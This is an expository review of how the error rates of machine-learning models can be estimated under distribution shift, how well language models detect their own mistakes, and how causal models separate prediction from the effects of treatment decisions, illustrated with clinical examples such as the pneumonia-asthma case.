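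The bound held in 99% of tests across 11 image collections, excluding networks trained to make old and new inputs look alike. But it was typically quite loose, with an average gap of 15 percentage points between the bound and the true error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, up to sampling error. The evidence for the assumption is therefore the bound's record on past shifts.

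Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, the loss usually used to train the critic can fail to find the one that disagrees most, even with unlimited data. The bound is then tighter than it should be and may be wrong. Their corrected loss found the strongest critic in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. Even so, when they set a small allowed risk of failure, the bound failed more often than that. This may be partly because their tests included networks trained to make old and new inputs look alike, for which Rosenfeld and Garg had already warned that the bound could fail.

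### How well the estimates work across many shifts

*ODP-Bench* (2025) is the broadest comparison. Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

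Nine of the ten methods were effective on artificially corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10, the kind of data on which researchers had mostly tested them, but none was effective on two collections of camera-trap pictures from new locations. ATC scored 0.95 on the corrupted photographs but 0.05 on chest X-rays from a group for which the models worked badly. Agreement between networks scored 0.99 on the photographs and −0.53 on the X-rays, which means it tended to rate the worse models as better on the X-rays.

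The results were worst on three datasets built around shortcuts. In one, the task was to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in the training data were women. When tested on blond men, the networks confidently labelled them as not blond. Error signals are most needed for this kind of failure. To check whether shortcuts were responsible, Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on single classes from another dataset, where there was no strong shortcut, and the methods worked much better.

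Another explanation applies to methods that compare a model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the older labelled data. Everyone in the test group of blond men has the same true label, so these methods would rate a perfect model, which would predict "blond" every time, as very inaccurate. Two such methods scored −0.92 and −0.83 on this group. A related approach did well in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), where most estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. It also uses the training labels as its reference, so it presumably works best when the mix of labels changes little.

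### Later outcomes and second sources

True outcomes often become known eventually, or a developer can pay to obtain some of them. The argument no longer applies to those cases, and even a few known outcomes can be very informative. Suppose the clinic sent samples from 20 patients without a fever to a laboratory. It could expect about 11 cases of flu if flu had become more common, 6 if another virus were going round, and 2 or 3 if the nurse were sending people home. The results would usually distinguish the first explanation from the last, though they would not give a precise estimate of accuracy.

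Statisticians can also combine a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. In prediction-powered inference, they use a model's predictions to estimate a quantity from all the cases, then correct the estimate for the model's average bias on the labelled ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this to a classifier's AUC and its true and false positive rates. It also covers samples that differ by covariate shift, but this again requires assuming what type of shift has occurred.

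Outcomes that arrive late describe past cases. A bank that learns today which loans from three years ago failed still has to assume that this year's borrowers resemble the earlier ones. It also never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

A second source can provide a check sooner. A laboratory test or a radiologist brings new information about the outcome, whereas another network trained on the same data does not. Its disagreement can be useful, but only under assumptions about how the networks' errors are related. Baek and colleagues mention an older method, by Jaffe and others, which assumes that classifiers make errors independently and do better than chance. In its simplest form, with two possible outcomes, three classifiers are enough. If classifiers i and j agree in a share a_ij of cases and have accuracies p_i and p_j, then

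$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose the three pairs of classifiers agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without any labels. But three classifiers that relied only on the same shortcut would always agree, so the same equations would give each an accuracy of 100%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, flag individual errors by training an ensemble on the old data and finding the new cases where its majority vote differs from the model's prediction. They then retrain the ensemble to keep disagreeing with the model on those cases, which helps it find more errors, and repeat both steps. On camera-trap pictures, the method estimated accuracy with at least 70% less error than earlier methods. The improvement in flagging individual errors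 was smaller, at least 4.7% on a standard measure.

Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if the ensemble is mostly right where the model is right, and if the ensemble's members are either right or disagree with each other where the model is wrong. This is an assumption about the true outcomes in the new setting, although they describe it as making no explicit assumption about the new data. A developer can't verify it without labels.

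### The same limit for people and causal models

This argument applies equally to people and to causal models. A doctor who takes the extra fevers as a sign of more flu also assumes something about what has changed, and so does an epidemiologist who writes down a causal model. The impossibility result is therefore no reason to prefer causal models, but it does make it important to ask which assumptions a method relies on, whether anyone has stated them, and whether people can check them before the outcomes arrive.

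ATC assumes that errors above the threshold and correct predictions below it will still be equal in number in the new setting. The clinic's staff could check this only by finding out who had flu. They could check the doctor's assumption by asking the nurse whether she had started sending people home, or by looking at the public health agency's counts of other viruses. In the argument, the model has no access to this outside information. A causal model can show where to look for it, because the type of shift to expect depends on the causes it describes.

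The methods based on unlabelled data also differ in how far their assumptions can be checked. A developer can partly check the assumption behind agreement between networks by seeing whether the points follow a line. Rosenfeld and Garg stated their assumption explicitly enough to predict which networks would break it, and their bound did fail more often for those networks.

An explicit assumption can still be wrong. An epidemiologist whose causal model included only flu as a cause of changes in fevers would estimate the clinic's accuracy at 88%, even if another virus had lowered it to 56%. A colleague who read the model could notice that it left out other viruses and suggest testing for them.

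## What language models can tell about their own errors

The clinic's flu model outputs only a diagnosis. A language model can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right, answer the same question twenty times, or review what it has just written. Its training text covers medicine, statistics and many of the ways people make mistakes. If any learned system can recognise its own errors, a language model should be able to, so it is the hardest test for the claim that such systems can't.

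### Four signals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network towards answers that score highly.

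Token probabilities are the error signal that takes the least computation to obtain. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" works like an image classifier's confidence. Longer answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and its probability is split between them.

Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase, such as "somewhat high", that a model gives when a user asks how sure it is. In a variant known as P(True), the user asks the model whether an answer is correct and takes the probability it assigns to the token "true" as its confidence.

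Semantic entropy measures how far repeated answers to the same question disagree in meaning. A second model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give a semantic entropy of 0. Seven answers of Paris, two of Lyon and one of Marseille give 0.80, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. Sampling this many answers takes a lot of computation, though *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to match the performance with 41% fewer samples.

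The last signal comes from a probe, a small classifier whose input is the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Unlike the other signals, this one requires labelled errors, because developers train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Base models are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of many trivia and mathematics questions, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

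Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily be improved. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by giving its most probable answer slightly less probability in those cases, and pretraining should find such a simple change. But the network can only make this change if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it requires a long calculation. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in a different one.

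Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds the easy improvements, and have only partial proofs of this. Their argument covers only questions like those in the training data, so it does not show that a model stays calibrated under distribution shift.

Post-training usually makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.2% to 19.3%. Putting the questions in chat format, as most users do, raised it further, to 22.0%. The increase varied widely between models. In chat format, the ECE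 went from 5.7% to 10.9% for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 6.2% to 42.1% for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

The models were also poorly calibrated when asked to state their confidence. When they rated each of the four options separately, the ECE of their stated percentages averaged 39% for base models and 61% for post-trained ones in chat format. A model that stated 100% for every option would have an ECE of 75%, because three of the four are wrong. P(True) had a lower average ECE, at 10% and 29% respectively. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but these results suggest that this may not hold for newer models.

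The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings. Since the answer was identical, the extra confidence can't have come from evidence that it was right. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces this overconfidence without retraining. But, as with temperature scaling, better calibration does not by itself separate right answers from wrong ones.

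Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration survived training on example conversations but not further training on preferences between pairs of answers. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after training on example conversations alone, whichever dataset the developers had used. Both findings could be right, since Nakkiran and colleagues' argument does not imply that calibration will survive on test questions that differ from the training conversations. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the right token, reduced the overconfidence with little effect on accuracy.

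### Why training and grading reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every statement in the training text were true. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that sorts answers into valid and false, by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid answers and random false ones, and prove that

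$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and err_class is the classifier's error rate. V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the classifier's threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364. If the classifier gets 10% of cases wrong and δ is zero, at least about 19.5% of the model's answers are false.

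Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a simpler version of this result, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

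Not every system has to hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never do so, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Post-training could make a model more likely to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly attributes poor calibration to developers rarely measuring it.

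Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for t = 2/3.) This argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing in current models they cause. The new scoring would help only if the model could estimate p well enough to tell when to abstain.

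### Errors that repeated sampling misses

Semantic entropy can detect errors like the wrong dates the model gave for Kalai's birthday. The model did not favour any one date, so its answers varied. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, and semantic entropy would then miss the error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well each signal detects the two kinds of error. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers. They counted the first answer as a repeated error if it was wrong and all the others matched it in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers, across four models and two collections of trivia and science questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

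| Signal | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same collection | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Among signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary, but it was useless for repeated errors. The failure on repeated errors is nearly true by definition, because an answer that never changes has the lowest possible entropy. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can look less certain than a repeated error.

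Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between responses, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. It proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

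A second model can also help detect repeated errors, because the two models mostly make different ones. A larger Llama model repeatedly made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made repeated errors. Tan and colleagues passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined it with the original probe. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to 0.79–0.88, even when both probes had been trained on the other collection. The method would fail on a misconception that both models had learned.

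### What labelled errors add

Probes, the only signal that used labelled errors, did best on repeated errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason why labelled errors matter. In their framework, a possible world is a set of true statements, and a detector doesn't know which of many worlds it is in. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would output any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the language model ever outputs anything false.

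They proved that a detector can do this if and only if it could also identify the world from true statements alone. Learning theorists have known since 1980 that few collections of worlds allow this. To see the difficulty, suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. The language model outputs every number, and the detector receives 1, 2, 3 and so on.

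1. If there is no limit, the detector must eventually conclude that the model outputs nothing false.
2. When it does, it has received only finitely many numbers, say up to 1,000. If the limit is 1,000, the model's 1,001 is false.
3. If no higher numbers arrive, the detector must therefore change its mind. The next number can then be 1,001, and the whole process can repeat for ever.

The paper's example, the multiples of an unknown number, is actually an easy case, because the smallest number the detector has received will eventually be the unknown number. This slip doesn't affect the theorem.

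If someone instead labels every possible statement as true or false, detection is always possible. The detector only has to check whether the language model would output any of the statements labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on human feedback, but the result is limited. Until someone else has labelled one of the model's errors, the detector may wrongly report that there are none. The theorem also does not establish how many labels a developer would need, or whether a detector trained on some errors will recognise new ones.

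### Detectors in new conditions

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested whether detectors transfer, using computer programs. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs for each of several hundred problems, then judged whether their own programs were correct by answering "Yes" or "No". The researchers ran tests to find out which programs were correct. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, the models' verdicts were right 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

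The researchers trained detectors to predict when a verdict was right, then tested them under different conditions. One set of tests switched between LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. Another kept the same kind of problem but switched between Python, C++ and Java.

They also tried a method based on intervening inside the network. If h_b and h_s are the internal states while the model judges programs b and s, the method replaces part of the first state with the corresponding part of the second:

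$$h_b + RR^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

Training chooses the matrix R so that the model, when judging b, then gives the verdict it gives on s. R picks out a six-dimensional part of the state that controls the verdict. A probe on only this part might ignore correlations that fail elsewhere. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right, before and after each shift.

| Model and signal | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | Same language → new language |
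|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.672 → 0.552 | 0.644 → 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.699 → 0.480 | 0.761 → 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe on the controlling part | 0.740 → 0.485 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.569 → 0.598 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.829 → 0.478 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, probe on the controlling part | 0.695 → 0.599 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

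On gpt-oss, the ordinary probe was the best of these signals on competition problems but did slightly worse than guessing on practical tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe on the controlling part still worked well in new languages, beating the best method that didn't use interventions by 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). It had no such advantage on gpt-oss, and no detector transferred reliably between the two collections. Finding what controls a verdict doesn't necessarily reveal whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the controlling part changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on that part was close to guessing.

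Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better. For Qwen3-Coder, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.759 in the original languages and 0.755 in new ones. But most of this success came from recognising difficult problems. When the researchers compared only programs written for the same problem, every method's AUROC in a new language fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. A probe given only the problem, before Qwen3-Coder had written any code, did about as well (0.891) as one applied while the model judged the finished program (0.886). These signals can help a programmer decide which problems need checking, but they are poor at picking the correct program out of ten attempts.

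Both models, like those in the calibration and sampling experiments, are small by the standards of 2026. The largest commercial models may do better, but these results don't show whether they do.

### Self-correction

A user can also ask a model to review and revise its answer. Without outside feedback, revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. If 70 of 100 answers are right at first, and revision corrects 6 wrong answers but makes 7 right ones wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

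According to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Huang and colleagues documented in 2024 that models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and later work found that revisions were unstable and depended on how the request was worded. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. But this overall finding covers methods that use outside feedback or extra training as well as unaided revision, so it is weak evidence that models can find their own errors. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained little from further correction and took much longer.

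Extra reasoning helps when the model already has the information it needs, but it cannot supply a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. In a smaller test by Campos and colleagues, reasoning also raised the accuracy of gpt-oss's verdicts on its own programs from 62.4% to 67.8%, typically using about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

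### Checks from outside the model

Running a program provides information that the model didn't have when it wrote the code. If the program returns the wrong result, the test fails however confident the model was. Tests take time, and someone has to write them and set up a system to run them on. They can also miss errors, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge about the tests they used to judge correctness. Confidence and probes are most useful for deciding which programs to test, though a threshold based on them will leave some confident errors untested.

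In mathematics, a formal proof can provide a stricter check. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. If a language model writes a proof in Lean, mathematicians don't have to check each step themselves, as they would for a proof in ordinary prose, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted to prove.

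## Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

A failed test or a rejected proof shows that an answer is wrong, but a correct prediction can still mislead a user who needs the answer to a different question. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how the patient would do in hospital and how they would do at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts how such patients do under the care they usually get.

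### The model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) describes eight methods, each fitted to 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score. Another method in the project, which produced rules that people could read, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

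The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, their risk is lower only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

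The team decided not to try the neural networks on patients and used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have corrected the networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective.

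Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of model to the project's data. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The model had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared (0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression), and asthma again lowered its predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected that both findings had the same explanation as the asthma result.

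An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but only after noticing that something is wrong with it. Deleting the asthma curve also doesn't give the right risk, because asthma then adds nothing to the predicted risk, while untreated asthma patients may be in much more danger than others. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said that the original model was good for health insurers and needed repair only before use in treatment decisions. That seems right, since an insurer mostly wants to know what will happen under the usual care.

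### Calibrated but harmful

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a hospital sends 90% of its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but only 20% of those without asthma.

| | Sent to intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on the ward | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

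The last column is an average over the two kinds of care:

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%, \qquad 0.2 \times 4\% + 0.8 \times 12\% = 10.4\%$$

A model that gives every patient with asthma a 7.5% risk of death and everyone else 10.4% is perfectly calibrated, and a held-out test on patients from the same hospital would confirm this. If the hospital ranks patients' need for intensive care by these risks, those with asthma come last. If all patients went to a general ward instead, 30% of those with asthma would die, compared with 12% of the others. Intensive care lowers the death rate by 25 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 8 for the others.

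Suppose the hospital has 1,000 such patients, of whom 100 have asthma. At present, 270 patients get intensive care (90 with asthma and 180 without), and about 101 die. If the hospital gave those 270 places to the patients with the highest predicted risk, all of them would go to patients without asthma, and about 116 patients would die. If it gave places to all 100 patients with asthma and to 170 others, about 99 would die.

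None of the error signals from the earlier sections would have given a warning, because the model had made no error and the patients were of a familiar kind. The chance of death given asthma rises from 7.5% to 30% only once the hospital acts on the prediction, so the hospital itself causes the concept shift.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The model and the hospital need different quantities, and ordinary conditional probability has notation for only one of them. A structural causal model can express both. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things:

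- a set of background variables U, which factors outside the model determine
- a set of variables V that the model explains
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from some of the other variables and some of the background ones
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In the hospital example, let A be asthma, C the kind of care and D death. The functions are

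$$A \leftarrow f_A(U_A), \qquad C \leftarrow f_C(A, U_C), \qquad D \leftarrow f_D(A, C, U_D)$$

The arrows in these formulas mean that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, not the reverse. U_C might include whether a bed was free that night, and U_D the strain of bacteria. In the model's graph, each variable has an arrow coming from every variable that appears in its function, so here the arrows are A → C, A → D and C → D. Bareinboim and colleagues require that the arrows never form a loop. Each function stays the same unless someone deliberately changes it.

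An intervention is such a change. The expression do(C = ward) means replacing the second function with C ← ward, so that everyone goes to the ward whether or not they have asthma. The other two functions and the distribution of the background variables stay the same. P(D given do(C = ward)) is the death rate in this altered model, while P(D given C = ward) is the death rate among patients whom doctors chose to put on the ward.

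Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two dice. X is their sum and Y is the first minus the second. Someone who observes that X is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so Y is certainly 0. But if someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, an intervention written do(X = 2), the chance that Y is 0 remains 1/6, because the report does not change the dice.

### The adjustment formula

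The hospital can't observe the altered model, but under some assumptions it can calculate the death rate there from its existing records. Suppose first that the background variables U_A, U_C and U_D are independent of each other. The probability of any combination of asthma, care and outcome is then a product of three factors, one for each function:

$$P(a, c, d) = P(a)\; P(c \text{ given } a)\; P(d \text{ given } a, c)$$

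Setting C to c from outside replaces the function for care, so the middle factor disappears. The other two are unchanged:

$$P(a, d \text{ given } do(c)) = P(a)\; P(d \text{ given } a, c)$$

Adding up over patients with and without asthma gives the adjustment formula:

$$P(d \text{ given } do(c)) = \sum_a P(d \text{ given } a, c)\; P(a)$$

Because 10% of patients have asthma, the death rate if everyone went to the ward would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.8%. The observed death rate on the ward is 12.2%, because only 10 of the 730 patients there have asthma. The formula corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of all patients. For patients with asthma alone, no weighting is needed, and the death rate would be the 30% in the table.

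The 30% estimate depends on the assumption that U_C and U_D are independent. This means that, among patients with asthma, those whom doctors sent to the ward were no more or less ill than those they sent to intensive care. Doctors would normally try to choose according to how ill patients are, which would make the assumption false. If they kept only the mildest cases on the ward, the estimate would be too low for what would happen if all patients with asthma went there. If the ward patients were mostly people too frail for intensive care, it would be too high.

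Without this assumption, the records give only a range for the death rate if everyone went to the ward. Of every 100 patients with asthma, 10 went to the ward and 3 of those 10 died. The other 90 might all have survived there or all have died, so the death rate with everyone on the ward could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. For patients without asthma, the same reasoning gives 9.6% to 29.6%. The two ranges overlap, so the records alone do not determine which group would do worse on the ward. A million more patients with the same frequencies would not narrow either range.

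In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) uses the same three-variable graph and openly acknowledges this. The graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it rules out no pattern in the data. The data can't support or refute the assumption that there is no further common cause, so the answer is only as reliable as that assumption.

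But a doctor could dispute it by pointing out that blood pressure also affects both care and survival. The hospital could then adjust for blood pressure too. Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for using a causal graph to tell which variables are enough to adjust for, but someone still has to supply the graph, or infer parts of it from data under further assumptions. The hospital also needs to have recorded those variables and the care each patient received. None of the 46 features that Caruana and colleagues list shows whether a patient went to intensive care, so nobody could have applied the formula to those features alone.

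### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to someone if things had gone differently. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three with one invented model of a drug. In it, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

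| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a patient who took the drug to survive? | 74%, compared with 32% for those who didn't take it |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25%, compared with 40% if nobody did |
| Counterfactual | Would a patient who died without the drug have survived with it? | In about 2% of cases |

The drug looks excellent in the first row because most of the people who take it are resistant, but giving it to everyone would be disastrous. The third row shows that the doctors chose well, since almost none of the untreated patients who died would have benefited from the drug, and about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died had they taken it.

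Researchers can answer questions at the second level with a randomised trial, because the trial assigns treatment at random. They usually can't use it to settle questions at the third level, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. In the asthma example, suppose a trial confirmed death rates of 30% on the ward and 5% in intensive care. Of 100 patients, 30 would die on the ward, and at most 5 of those 30 would have died in intensive care too. Intensive care would therefore have prevented between 83% and 100% of the deaths on the ward, and the trial data can't narrow that range.

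### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. Complete knowledge here means knowing the exact probabilities, so more data or computing power would not remove this limit.

The proof requires a second model that matches the true one at the lower level but differs from it at the higher one. For the step from association to intervention, such a model always exists. If the variables are correlated, one can build a model in which a single background variable causes them all and none affects any other. This model reproduces every correlation exactly, but in it, intervening on one variable has no effect on the others.

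A harder case is a treatment that shows no correlation with recovery at all. Suppose half of all patients take it, and half of those who take it recover, as do half of those who don't. The obvious explanation is that it does nothing. But there may be four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
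| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The treatment would help only the patients in the second row, who never take it, so the records would be identical to those for a useless treatment. Giving this treatment to everyone would still raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

The word "almost" allows for exceptions at the step from intervention to counterfactuals. If Y always simply copies X, for example, experiments determine every counterfactual about them. Such models form a set of measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all possible models has zero probability of being an exception, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states separately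 that, without assumptions, correlation never determines all the effects of interventions.

Despite the theorem, observations combined with a graph often do identify a causal effect, as with the adjustment formula. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking the theorem as an argument that causal inference is impossible. The theorem resembles Garg and colleagues' result about error rates under an unknown shift. In both, the same data fit several possibilities, and choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data.

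### Predictions that change their own outcome

The hospital that moved its asthma patients to the ward would eventually see from later data that its model was wrong, though too late for those patients. The model predicted a 7.5% risk of death for them, and 30% would die.

Sometimes later data appear to confirm a harmful model instead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those who will live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has been growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worse prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,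 so the centre is withholding it from the people it would help.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. Before the change, 50 of every 100 patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, only 40 survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups has widened, which makes it easier for the model to separate survivors from the others. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

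van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases exist under simple conditions. Patients fall into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model now decides which group gets treatment. In simulations, they also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects. These results don't show how often it happens in real hospitals. There is a plausible setting for it, however. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores specifically to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly.

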